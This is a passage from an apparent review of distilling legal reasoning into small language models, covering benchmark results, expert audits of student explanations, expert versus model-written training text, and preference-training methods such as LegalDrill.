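The final student trained on GPT-3.5's rewordings of Glannon's analyses and on the questions GPT-3.5 had invented. It came 15th of 20 in the competition, with an F1 of 51.43 and an accuracy of 61.22%. GPT-3.5, prompted to reason step by step, had an F1 of 43.81 and an accuracy of 45.92%. A copy of Llama-2 trained only on labels had an F1 of 31.25 and an accuracy of 35.33%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

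Accuracy can be misleading here because about 80% of the original development items are labeled "incorrect", so a program that always gave that answer would probably be more accurate than the student. The bottom entry's scores suggest that 25 of the 98 test candidates are correct. If so, each model's two scores are enough to calculate how many candidates it accepted, because only one set of counts fits both.

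| Model | F1 | Accuracy | Candidates accepted | Rightly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "incorrect" | 42.7 | 74.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Student, reworded analyses only | 50.00 | 59.18% | 31 | 8 |
| Student, with invented questions too | 51.43 | 61.22% | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, the teacher | 43.81 | 45.92% | 54 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 65.88 | 72.45% | 30 | 14 |

The student accepted 29 of the 98 candidates, and eight of those were correct. Picking 29 at random would find seven or eight correct ones on average. GPT-3.5 accepted 54 and found 13 correct ones, while random picks would find about 14. So on this test neither model could really tell correct candidates from incorrect ones, and the student outscored its teacher by rejecting more candidates. On the 185 development items, which are easier, the two had almost the same F1 score (55.87 and 55.29).

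The label-only student is also a weak baseline. It trained on each of its 565 items once and apparently did not even learn that most candidates are wrong. Other models have learned more from labels alone. LegalBERT, an older and much smaller model that writes no explanations, scored 65.73 and 76.92%. It accepted 21 candidates, nine of them correctly. Bongard and colleagues reported this result as the best of 15 runs on an earlier test set of 91 items, so it probably overstates the model's performance somewhat.

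### The expert review

The two reviewers were Philippe Jougleux, an associate professor of law at European University Cyprus, and Helen Bougas, a law student at Southern Methodist University in Texas. They read 32 of the final student's explanations. All 32 were from the development items, because the researchers did not have Glannon's analyses of the test items.

The reviewers compared the student's explanations with Glannon's analysis in 16 cases where the student had predicted the right label, and judged that eight agreed. If those 16 are typical, only about a third of the student's answers on the development items had both the right label and an explanation that agreed with Glannon's analysis.

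In the other 16 cases the label was wrong. The reviewers found 12 of these explanations clear enough to diagnose. They attributed eight to gaps in legal knowledge, including two that confused federal with state courts, and four to poor reasoning.

### A right label with a false reason

Connors, a programmer in the Northern District of Texas, writes software at home for Ace Corporation. Ace has its headquarters in the Northern District of Illinois and will use the software at its office in Connors's district. Ace refuses to pay, and Connors sues for $200,000 in federal court in the Northern District of Texas. The candidate answer is correct that the court could transfer the case to the Northern District of Illinois but probably would not.

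The transfer statute, section 1404(a) of Title 28, raises two questions. The first is whether the court has the power to transfer the case to Illinois. It does if Connors could have sued there originally, and he could have, because Ace resides there. The second is whether a transfer would serve the convenience of the parties and witnesses and the interest of justice. Glannon thinks it would not, because Connors did the work in Texas and dealt with Ace's staff there, and Ace can easily defend a case where it has an office.

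The student also wrote that the court had the power to transfer the case to Illinois but probably would not. It explained that Illinois was the wrong venue because "the case should have been filed in the Texas district". But Illinois is a proper venue, and Connors did file in Texas. The explanation also contradicts the student's claim that the court had the power to transfer, because if Connors could not have sued in Illinois, the court would normally have no power to send the case there.

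Chlapanis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of legal knowledge. A filter that checks only the answer would keep the explanation, since the label is right. The error would affect the score only if the question changed. For example, a student that relied on the same premise would wrongly say no if asked whether Connors could have sued in Illinois.

### A wrong label from sensible general advice

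Czonka loses his job at NorthStar at 59 and sues for age discrimination. One of his supervisors, Roh, has just retired and is about to move to South Korea. NorthStar arranges to take Roh's deposition, which is testimony under oath before the trial. The candidate answer is that Czonka's lawyer should prepare fully and cross-examine Roh as if at trial. This is correct, because Rule 32(a)(4) lets a party use a deposition at trial when the witness is unavailable, and the lawyer may have no other chance to question Roh.

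The student rejected the candidate. It wrote that a plaintiff who plans to call Roh as a witness should hold back at the deposition to preserve opportunities at trial. This is reasonable general advice, since a lawyer who cross-examines hard at a deposition shows the other side what to prepare for. But it assumes Roh will be at the trial. The student also seems to have mixed up the parties. The introduction to the question explains that when a witness is leaving the country, the side that wants to use the testimony arranges the deposition, and here that side is NorthStar.

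The student applied a familiar pattern to facts that did not fit it. More legal knowledge would not have helped much, because everything the student needed was in the text it had just read.

### Agreement with the book and legal soundness

The reviewers compared the student's explanations only with Glannon's analysis, and an explanation can differ from that analysis without being wrong. For example, in the Connors case, a student might have written that courts give weight to the plaintiff's choice of court. That is a good reason to refuse a transfer, but Glannon does not mention it.

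Sometimes the analysis is itself only an opinion. One question supposes that Congress has passed a two-year time limit for state-law claims in federal court, and asks whether the court should apply it to a claim that state law allows for four years. Glannon writes that there is "a strong argument" that Congress could do this. A careful explanation could take the other side. (The student's did not. It simply stated that a federal court should not dismiss a claim under a federal time limit if state law permits the claim.)

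Explanations can also agree with the book and still contain errors. The reviewers accepted the student's explanation of Whitney's skiing accident, although it leaves out Rhode Island's rule. They also accepted one about a company, AE, whose answer to a lawsuit did not respond to the allegation that its driver was working at the time of an accident. Under Rule 8(b)(6), AE therefore admitted the allegation. The student's explanation misstates this rule as requiring a defendant "to deny only a part of the accusation if not admitting the whole", and it omits that silence counts as an admission.

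The instructions probably encouraged this leniency. Reviewers had to judge whether the model had understood the reasoning behind the answer or had been right by chance, and whether its explanation seemed plausible and consistent with the book's, but they were not asked to check every statement. They might well have passed fewer than eight in a stricter review.

### How far the result goes

With 16 explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the share that agrees with Glannon runs from roughly 28% to 72%. Even that range holds only if the 16 were a random sample and the reviewers made no mistakes. The paper doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other.

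The review shows that the student reached some of its right answers through flawed reasoning, but it cannot show that the flaws came from the teacher. Nobody reviewed Llama-2's explanations before it was trained, a step the medical audit took with its student, and nobody checked the explanations GPT-3.5 wrote for the training set.

The student's remark about the Texas district in the Connors case may have come from GPT-3.5's training questions. One of the worked examples given to GPT-3.5 treats the plaintiff's home as the proper venue. If GPT-3.5 repeated that false rule in the questions it invented, the student could have learned it from them. But Llama-2 might have written the same thing without this training. To find out, someone would need to search the training data, which are public, for the rule and also put the Connors question to the original Llama-2.

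### Later reviews

Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest later review. Their student models predict the statute, charge and prison sentence in Chinese criminal cases. In a pilot, one reviewer with a legal background rated 400 cases. In the main study, three legal experts rated the reasoning of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 800 cases: the original model, a version trained on the teacher's explanations, and that version after further reinforcement learning. The experts saw the three versions' reasoning in random order, without knowing which version had written which, and marked each of the four steps as satisfactory or not. Their agreement was substantial (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

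| | Original model | Trained on explanations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts step satisfactory | 62% | 71% | 88% |
| Statute step satisfactory | 51% | 66% | 81% |
| Charge step satisfactory | 49% | 59% | 77% |
| Sentence step satisfactory | 28% | 47% | 70% |
| F1 for the statute, whole test set | 61.8 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| F1 for the charge, whole test set | 57.3 | 87.1 | 92.8 |

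This is the closest legal counterpart to the medical audit's comparison before and after training, but here the reasoning improved, even though the teacher had seen the court's judgment in every case. Part of the gain may come from more complete responses. The original model wrote all four steps in only 44% of its responses, against 92% after training on explanations, and an expert could hardly approve a missing step. The experts also rated whole steps, so a false sentence in a generally good step might not have counted against it.

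The answers improved much more than the reasoning did. Nearly every case has a single charge, so the F1 for the charge is close to the share of cases in which the model named the right one. After training on explanations, the model named the right charge in about 87 cases in 100, but the experts accepted the charge step in only 59. So at least 28 of the 87 right charges, or about a third, came with a step that the experts rejected. For the original model, the same calculation gives at least 8 of 57, or about one in seven. Both figures assume that the 800 cases resemble the whole test set.

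Kang and colleagues also tested whether the models' reasoning follows the facts. Their legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The original model changed its statute, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction 43% of the time, and the student trained on explanations did so 61% of the time.

Other recent studies of legal student models rely on automatic scoring. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, a language model compared the students' summaries of 1,049 Canadian judgments with the arguments that experts had marked as important. After the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on summaries by GPT-5-mini, it left out 36% of the arguments instead of 56%, but it contradicted 14.4% of them instead of 10.2%. The share it contradicted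 rose because the student covered more arguments and so had more chances to get one wrong. Of the arguments it covered, it contradicted about 23% both before and after training. An 8-billion-parameter student improved on both measures.

*Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) scores a student on 50 questions by how closely its wording matches the teacher's, so the student gains credit for copying the teacher's errors. The researchers also tried a model as judge but rejected its scores as unreliable, partly because it gave 15 answers the lowest mark for faithfulness even though they closely matched the teacher's text. The judge may be unreliable, but an answer can share most of its words with the teacher's and still get the law wrong.

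Lawyers have graded general models more often than trained students. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), two licensed Greek lawyers scored models' answers to 87 bar exam questions, judging the facts, the articles cited and the analysis. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), annotators with legal training compared models' reasoning, step by step, with that of the European Court of Human Rights. Graders could use either method on a student and its teacher with the same questions, which would help show which errors the two share.

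## Explanations written by experts as training data

Student models often learn less from explanations written by experts than from those written by another model, even though the experts' explanations should contain fewer legal errors. Experts write for people, who can fill in missing steps, while a small model may learn more from an explanation it could almost have written itself.

### With and without the expert's analysis

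The most direct legal test is a small comparison by Chlapanis and colleagues. They trained one Llama-2-7B student on GPT-3.5's rewordings of Glannon's analyses. For another student, GPT-3.5 explained the answers from its own knowledge, without the analyses. Both then answered the 185 development items:

| Source of the explanations | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own knowledge | 49.99 | 60.76 |
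| Glannon's analysis, reworded by GPT-3.5 | 50.88 | 65.08 |

The accuracy gap is 4.3 points, or about eight items. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points (√(0.65 × 0.35 / 185) ≈ 0.035). If the two students' errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −6 to +14 points.

Both students answered the same items, which probably narrows that interval. But a gap of eight items is significant at the 5% level only if the students disagreed on 12 items or fewer. Students trained on different texts probably disagreed on many more. F1, the better measure for this dataset, rose by less than one point.

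Chlapanis and colleagues call the expert-grounded explanations "a superior reasoning signal" in their abstract, but in the paper itself they call the improvement slight and leave a manual comparison of the explanations to future research. That comparison matters more than the scores, because Glannon's analyses could have made the explanations much sounder without changing many labels. The two legal experts reviewed only the final student, so their findings cannot replace that comparison.

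The analyses also had little chance to help in this test, because the questions usually state the rule and some analyses are nearly empty. An expert's analysis would probably add more to questions that don't state the rule, such as those in the Chinese judicial exam.

### Bar exam explanations in two styles

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* tests whether the style of an expert's explanation matters. The researchers collected 1,514 practice questions for the Multistate Bar Examination, the multiple-choice part of the licensing exam in most US states. Each came with a study-guide explanation, usually brief and informal. The researchers had Llama 3 70B rewrite every explanation in IRAC form. They then trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B separately on the original and rewritten versions of the dataset and tested them on 200 other questions.

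The researchers did not check the rewritten explanations and acknowledge that the rewriter may have introduced errors. In their one example of an addition, a state licenses only barbers who graduated from a barber school there. The study guide explains that a state may not shield its own institutions or residents from competition. It also rejects option B because the requirement depends on where the school is, not where the barber lives.

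Llama 3 70B added the name of the doctrine, the Dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that interfere with trade between states. The addition is correct and arguably an improvement, but the model also dropped the reason for rejecting option B and concluded that the requirement is an "undue burden" on commerce, whereas the study guide's objection was protectionism. Courts almost always strike down laws that discriminate against out-of-state business, but they weigh burdens against benefits when a law treats everyone alike. A student trained on this explanation could learn to apply the more lenient test to a discriminatory law.

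The researchers conclude that the IRAC structure improves performance. Their main evidence is that Llama 3's accuracy changed more predictably as the number of training examples grew. R², which measures how closely points follow a fitted curve, was 0.839 for the IRAC version and 0.248 for the original explanations.

However, R² measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, not how high they are. A student that scores 50%, 51% and 52% as its training set grows has an R² of 1, while one that scores 56%, 54% and 57% has an R² of about 0.1, although it is more accurate at every size. The researchers report that the two versions gave Llama 3 similar ranges of accuracy and that the structure made almost no difference for Llama 2.

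Another result supports the claim somewhat better. The researchers tried many combinations of prompt and response format and listed the three most accurate for each size of training set. For the trained Llama 3 models, 15 of the 18 listed combinations use the IRAC version, compared with nine of 18 for Llama 2. But the top scores are often within a point or two of each other on a 200-question test. The IRAC students' prompts also asked for the four IRAC parts, so the training text was not the only difference.

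Most of Llama 3's improvement came from learning the response format. Training on 20 questions per subject raised its average accuracy from 35.8% to 52.5%, but it also cut the share of responses with no readable answer, which counted as wrong, from 30.5% to 1.6%. Among readable responses, accuracy rose from about 51% to 53%. Llama 2's accuracy on readable responses rose more, from about 32% to 39% with the full training set.

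### Summaries of Canadian judgments

*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* compared expert text directly with teacher text, and students trained on the expert text did clearly worse. The study trained students on 1,000 Canadian judgments paired with summaries by legal experts, by GPT-5-mini or by Qwen3-14B. It broke the arguments that experts had marked as important into single facts, then scored each student on roughly the share of those facts that its summary correctly covered.

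| Student | Untrained | Expert summaries | GPT-5-mini summaries | Qwen3-14B summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.408 | 0.599 | 0.553 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.522 | 0.599 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.631 | 0.571 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 | 0.526 | 0.741 | 0.781 |

The expert summaries helped the two smallest students and harmed the two largest. The 8-billion-parameter student lost 13 points after training on them but improved after training on either teacher's summaries. With Qwen3-14B's summaries, it scored higher than Qwen3-14B itself, which got 0.738.

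The smallest student is an exception to the teacher models' advantage over experts. It did better with expert summaries than with GPT-5-mini's, by 0.046, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). It did better with Qwen3-14B's summaries than with the expert ones, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Some of the larger students trained on expert summaries wrote fluently about the procedural history or one side's allegations but left out the court's decision. One well-formed summary of 265 words scored zero. Smaller students sometimes stopped after one sentence, which in one case gave only the sum the plaintiff received in costs.

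The teachers' summaries also led some small students to contradict more facts. GPT-5-mini's summaries had this effect on the two smallest students, and Qwen3-14B's only on the smallest, whose share of contradicted facts rose from 10.2% to 12.2%. The researchers did not report contradictions for students trained on expert summaries, which may have covered less but made fewer mistakes.

### Why a model's text can be easier to learn

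The researchers think that the teachers' summaries were closer to what the students would have written anyway. They measured this with perplexity, which follows from the training loss L and the number of tokens n:

perplexity = exp(L / n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the student's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Across the four untrained students, the median perplexity ranged from 10 to 19 for Qwen3-14B's summaries, 14 to 29 for GPT-5-mini's and 34 to 77 for the experts'. Some expert summaries had perplexities in the thousands.

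This would explain why Qwen3-14B was the better teacher, even though the two teachers' own summaries scored almost the same. A shared model family cannot be the whole reason, because Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different company, rose from 0.691 to 0.746 with Qwen3-14B's summaries and fell to 0.482 with the experts'.

The researchers describe the link with perplexity as a correlation, and their results contain a counterexample. GPT-5-mini's summaries had lower perplexity than the experts' for every student, but the smallest student learned more from the experts' summaries.

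The data preparation may also have put the expert summaries at a disadvantage. The training judgments were cut off after 4,096 tokens, and a court's ruling often comes at the end. An expert who had read the whole judgment could summarize a ruling that the student never saw. If the teacher models received only the shortened text, their summaries would have matched it better.

Summarization is also a poor guide to answering legal questions. A judgment contains everything its summary needs, so an expert's knowledge of other law adds little. Most of the students' improvement came from ten training judgments, which is enough to show a student what a summary should include but not to teach it much law. To answer a legal question, the student may have to supply the rule, and a wrong rule can sound as familiar as the right one. An omission can also do more damage in an answer than in a summary, which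 loses only part of its score for leaving out one reason. For example, an argument about Whitney's skiing accident fails without Rhode Island's rule.

In mathematics, rewording human solutions made them more useful. *Shape of Thought* compares several training sets for Gemma-2, with 500 competition problems as the test:

| Training solutions | 2-billion-parameter student | 9-billion-parameter student |
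|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% | 30% |
| Written by people, reworded by a model | 20% | 37% |
| Written by a model, right answer | 23% | 34% |
| Written by a model, wrong answer | 19% | 32% |

The rewording model had instructions to preserve the content and add nothing, so the improvement seems to come from the wording. But perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, so it may not be a good measure of how easy a text is to learn.

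Errors still lowered the smaller student's accuracy, which fell from 23% to 18% when the researchers replaced a quarter of the model's solutions that reached the right answer with entirely flawed ones. It fell to 14% when half were flawed and to 8% when all were. Differences of one or two points in these results could be due to chance, but the decline is steady.

Besides using unfamiliar wording, experts skip steps that their readers can work out. In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-7B directly on human solutions to hard mathematics problems made it perform worse than before. Training it on explanations it had written after seeing only the final answers also lowered its performance.

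They instead gave a copy of the student the complete human solution and had it write a more detailed version that filled the gaps. This version combines the expert's content with the student's own way of writing. But as with other explanations generated with the answer shown, a model that knows the expert's next result may force a step to reach it. The researchers therefore penalized the student for reasoning like a copy that had seen only the intermediate results.

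This method increased the share of problems with at least one right answer in 128 attempts by up to 31%. That gain is useful if a program can identify the right attempt, but less useful to a lawyer who reads one answer. On science questions outside the training data, the same student's accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 34.1% to 35.1%.

Glannon's analysis of Whitney's accident has a similar gap, and a model that misunderstood *Klaxon* could introduce an error while filling it.

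Familiar wording may also matter less for knowledge than for method. *TraceForge* (2026) replaced a strong teacher's reasoning with reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. Scores on two programming tests rose by 3.7 and 7.1 points, but on three tests of knowledge, the results for all five training sets were within 1.6 points of each other. Legal questions need both knowledge and method, so the advantage of familiar wording might be smaller in law than in programming.

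### The student's own answers

The text most familiar to a student model is its own. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model did better on competition mathematics when trained on its own reasoning than when trained on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) applied this idea to Japanese law. Qwen3.8-27B answered 383 questions from the bar exams of 2019 to 2023, with relevant statutes and case summaries in its prompt. It got 238 exactly right. Shin randomly selected 150 of these correct answers, kept their reasoning word for word, added 91 contract reviews and trained the same model on the combined set. The table shows its scores on two later exams, out of 175 points.

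| | 2024 exam | 2026 exam |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, average of four runs | 111.8 | 108.3 |
| After training, average of four runs | 115.0 | 115.8 |
| Before training, vote over four runs | 123 | 118 |
| After training, vote over four runs | 129 | 130 |

The trained model did better in seven of eight paired runs and tied in the other. But each exam has only 77 questions, and the 95% intervals for the gains in the vote include zero (−8 to +22 points in 2024, −1 to +26 in 2026). The gain on 3,460 true/false statements was statistically clearer, but some of those statements come from the same exams as the training answers.

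Training a student model on its own answers cannot teach it any law it does not already know or find in its prompt. It can make the model use a successful approach more consistently, but that benefit seems to run out quickly. Training on 877 answers instead of 150 gave lower vote scores, 123 on both exams.

Answer length mattered too. In another experiment, Shin trained the model on 15,000 synthetic examples, most of them very short. Its exam answers shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 300, and its score on the 2026 exam fell from 105 to 70. A developer who trains on brief expert notes might see the same effect, even if every note is correct.

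Shin used an answer filter, so false statements could remain in the 150 training answers. One of the trained model's own answers shows how. On a 2026 question about managing another person's affairs without their request, the model chose the right option but supported one point with a Supreme Court docket number that was not in the material it had received and that Shin could not verify.

The contract reviews drew on expert knowledge. The model wrote them with the official commentary on government model contracts as a private reference. In the first version, 229 of 300 reviews mentioned that reference, so Shin discarded them and filtered and rewrote the next batch. The reviews still did not help. On new clauses, the share of the commentary's points that the model found went from 24% before training to 22% after, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 47.5%. (Opus also did the grading, which may have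 favoured its own answers.)

Shin thinks closing this gap probably requires reviews by experts or by a stronger teacher. The trained model was also weak in constitutional and patent law, where Shin believes much of the necessary knowledge is in case law and specialist commentary. Expert text seems most promising for such subjects, but Shin did not test it.

### When experts disagree

A second expert might not accept the expert's text that this comparison has so far treated as correct. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts whether passages from French judgments applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two experts judged 1,015 pairs of passages and articles. They agreed on 66.6%, for a kappa of only 0.33. One saw an implied application in 50% of the pairs and the other in 67%.

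These pairs were deliberately hard. OpenAI's o3 had already answered yes to all of them, which filtered out the obvious negatives. On 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same two experts disagreed only twice.

In one disputed passage, the court treats a copy of a credit offer as only "a beginning of proof in writing". Article 1361 of the Civil Code uses the same phrase, and one expert concluded that the court was applying that article. A second expert disagreed because consumer credit has its own code and its own rules of proof. The third expert, who decided the disputed cases, agreed with the second. If the first expert had written the training explanation, the student would have learned to apply Article 1361, and a check for false quotations would not have caught the error.

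Models made more mistakes on the disputed pairs. When the final label was no, the best combination of models wrongly answered yes in 14.3% of the disputed cases and 8.4% of the others. The models' confidence was also less reliable on disputed pairs, which suggests that training on one expert's opinion could make a student model overconfident.

Legal experts can agree on which facts matter and still disagree on the outcome. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), experts marked the passages that mattered in human rights cases. They agreed more about those passages when they predicted different outcomes than when they predicted the same one. The experts suggested that they may have chosen the same facts but interpreted them differently. A developer who checks only whether two experts cite the same facts could miss a legal disagreement between them.

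One remedy is to have two experts judge a sample before anyone writes the training text. Where they disagree for good reasons, the explanation can set out both readings, which gives the student model an example of a legal question with no certain answer.

### How to use an expert's time

Having experts write every explanation would cost too much. *LegalDrill* calls collecting legal reasoning by hand at scale "prohibitively expensive", and Mendes and colleagues estimate that an expert solution to a very hard problem can cost $1,000 or more. Even at 15 minutes each, the explanations for the 565 training items in the civil procedure experiment would take about 141 hours to write.

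That effort makes most sense for questions that available models cannot answer, such as the patent questions that Shin's model failed. For other questions, the developer can often use analysis that experts have already written in textbooks, commentaries and judgments. A model can reword it and fill in the missing steps, but someone then needs to compare the result with the original. In the barber example, the rewritten explanation sounds more legal than the study guide but gives a different reason for the decision.

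Correcting a model's explanation may be a better use of an expert's time than writing a new one. If GPT-3.5 mistakes a forum-selection clause for a choice-of-law clause, a lawyer can fix that step and leave the rest alone. The student still gets mostly familiar text, and the correction changes the words that matter legally. No experiment in this section tested this approach, so its advantage over rewording is only a reasonable guess.

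An expert can also audit a random sample of explanations. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) notes that expert evaluation is too slow and expensive for large datasets, but a developer can estimate the error rate from a sample. If a lawyer finds flaws in 30 of 100 explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the dataset's error rate is roughly 22% to 40%. At five minutes per explanation, the audit would take a little over eight hours.

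The audit should include the prompts. A lawyer could have corrected the venue errors in the prompt's worked examples in a few minutes, before GPT-3.5 wrote any questions.

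## Training methods that score the reasoning as well as the answer

When a lawyer corrects an explanation, the developer has a flawed version and a sound one. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the sound version, while preference training uses both, making the sound version more probable relative to the flawed one. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own explanations and receives a numerical reward for each.

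Either method can still ignore the reasoning if the reward depends only on the answer. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) notes that such a reward gives no useful feedback on a response that predicts the right sentence for the wrong reasons. The paper adds a second reward for identifying the factors behind the sentence, such as the amount of money involved or whether the act took place in public.

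### Preference pairs from the student's own errors

*LegalDrill* creates preference pairs without a lawyer. The students are two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher is either GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B. Each question has a yes/no answer and comes with the contract, policy or statute it concerns. The method has five steps:

1. The student answers the training questions and explains its reasoning.
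2. The teacher model, acting as an auditor, compares each response with the correct answer. It diagnoses any error and writes a general instruction for reproducing it, such as to find a condition that limits a right and then ignore the condition.
3. The teacher applies these instructions to other questions. For each one it writes a flawed response that ends in the wrong answer, and then a corrected response.
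4. The student rates both responses, and the researchers keep the pairs in which it rates the flawed one higher.
5. The student trains on the corrected responses by supervised fine-tuning, and then on the pairs.

The researchers can repeat the process with the updated student, but most of the improvement comes in the first two rounds.

In step 4, the student has to label each response "correct" or "incorrect". Its rating s is the probability of "correct" divided by the combined probability of the two words. The difficulty score of a pair is:

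D = s(flawed response) − s(corrected response)

If the student gives the flawed response 0.8 and the corrected one 0.6, D is 0.2. A positive D means the flawed response misled the student. The researchers keep pairs with D above a threshold, so that training concentrates on what the student gets wrong.

### The preference loss

The training on pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO). It compares the student with a frozen copy of itself from before the update. For each response y, let Δ(y) be the logarithm of the student's probability for that text minus the logarithm of the frozen copy's probability. The loss for one pair is:

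L = −log σ(β[Δ(corrected) − Δ(flawed)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the gap. At the start both Δ values are zero, so the loss is about 0.69. It falls as the corrected response gains probability relative to the flawed one. With β at 0.1, a gap of 10 lowers the loss to 0.31. In a 200-token explanation, a rise of only about 5% in the average token's probability produces that gap.

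The loss compares whole responses and does not mark the sentence that contains the error. But if two responses begin with the same words, those words have the same probability in both and cancel out in the comparison. A pair in which a lawyer has changed one sentence would therefore give a more precise signal than two responses that the teacher wrote separately.

A bigger limitation of LegalDrill's pairs is that every flawed response ends in the wrong answer. The student can lower the loss partly by learning which verdict is right, without learning why. It never sees a pair in which both responses reach the right verdict but only one has sound reasons. The rejected response in such a pair would resemble the student's explanation in the Connors case, which had the right label but a false premise about venue. A developer could ask the teacher for flawed explanations that end in the right answer,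 but LegalDrill's prompt requires them to end in the wrong one.

### When the teacher prefers the wrong response

One of the published pairs concerns a phone app's privacy policy. The question is whether the policy describes ad networks, analytics services or other third parties collecting the user's MAC address, a number that identifies a device. The clause quoted in the responses lists a Wi-Fi MAC address among the data the application may collect and refers to a section called "Automatic Data Collection and Advertising" for examples. The dataset's answer is yes.

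In the preferred response, the teacher writes that the clause allows third parties to collect the data, which is not in the quoted text. It also writes that the clause restricts precise location data, a claim that seems to come from the error instruction, which was about a different question. According to the rejected response, the clause mentions only collection by the application. "Yes" may still be correct because of another part of the policy, but the quoted text better supports the rejected response's argument.

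The trained student's response to this question has the same weakness. Its reasoning is that the policy does not prohibit collection by third parties and that automatic collection often involves them. A student that assumes whatever a document does not prohibit is permitted could do real damage when used to review contracts.

LegalDrill's selection rule could make such mislabelled pairs more common in the training data. Suppose that the teacher prefers the wrong response in 5% of pairs, and that the student disagrees with the teacher on 70% of those but on only 20% of the sound pairs. These figures are illustrative, since the paper does not report any. Out of 1,000 pairs:

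| | Before selection | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pairs | 50 | 35 |
| Sound pairs | 950 | 190 |
| Mislabelled share | 5% | about 16% |

The rule keeps pairs on which the student and the teacher disagree. In some of these, the student is right and the teacher's label is wrong. The better the student is at judging responses, the more these mislabelled pairs accumulate.

LegalDrill's students probably don't judge responses well enough for selection to have its full effect on the share of mislabelled pairs. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, after human annotators had confirmed which response was better. Qwen3-0.6B picked the better one 55.4% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 67.7%. At those rates, selection would raise a mislabelled share of 5% to about 6% with the smaller student and 10% with the larger one.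 A lawyer who audits the pairs should sample them after selection, because a sample from the full set would understate the mislabelled share in the training data. The audit would be manageable, since LegalDrill got its best results with only 1,000 to 2,000 pairs.

### LegalDrill's results

The researchers measured accuracy and had Qwen3-8B judge the reasoning. They gave the judge the correct answer and told it to fail any response that contained a legal error or reached the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy, then the share of responses that passed the judge, for the 1.7-billion-parameter student taught by Qwen3-30B.

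| Test | Untrained student | Trained student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer contracts | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Types of contract clause | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| SARA entailment | 0.66 / 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.51 |
| Privacy policies | 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.65 |

In SARA entailment, a model must decide whether a statement about tax law follows from a simplified statute and a set of facts. This task has the widest gaps between accuracy and reasoning scores. GPT-4o scored 0.83 for accuracy and 0.62 for reasoning, so the judge detected an error in the reasoning for about a quarter of its right answers. The student's share was 44% before training and barely lower, at 42%, afterward. Its reasoning score rose mainly because it gave more right answers, not because those answers were better supported.

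The results were better on a private dataset of powers of attorney, for which legal experts had supplied the yes/no answers. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the same student's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.92 and its reasoning score from 0.50 to 0.73. The share of right answers with a detected error in the reasoning fell from 36% to 21%.

All these reasoning scores depend on a fairly weak judge, Qwen3-8B. On the pairs that Huang and colleagues collected, it picked the better response 75.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best model they tested. LegalDrill's judge had the advantage of seeing the correct answer, but that was only a "yes" or "no". LegalDrill does not report that lawyers checked the judge or the teacher's corrected responses. Its students trained with DPO were more accurate than those trained only by supervised fine-tuning, but that comparison does not cover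 the reasoning.

### Checking each step

In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate verifier model to score every step of an argument. They used the verifier to correct explanations as the main model wrote them, not as a reward in training. The task was to predict whether a court would support the plaintiff's claim, and the training data came from 58,130 Hong Kong cases.

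The verifier gives each step three scores:

- Correctness: whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic.
- Progressiveness: whether it moves the argument toward a judgment.
- Potential: how often the argument reaches the court's actual decision when a model continues it from this step several times.

Only the lowest of the three scores counts. If it is below 0.5, a second component assigns the error to one of eight types that the researchers drew up with legal experts, and applies a matching remedy. It retrieves statutes and precedents for a misapplied principle, and runs a calculation for a wrong compensation amount.

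Taking the lowest score is sensible because potential alone, like an answer filter, can miss a false step that still leads to the right decision. The correctness score has to catch that step. GPT-4 produced the correctness labels for training the verifier by comparing each step with the court's own reasoning.

With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, accuracy was 74.5% without the verifier and 80.3% with it. Generating ten complete arguments and letting the verifier choose the best one gave 76.8%, so repairing bad steps worked better than choosing among complete arguments. According to GPT-4, the responses also covered more of the points in the court's judgment (64.6% against 56.5%). Shi and colleagues did not measure how many false steps remained in the corrected arguments.

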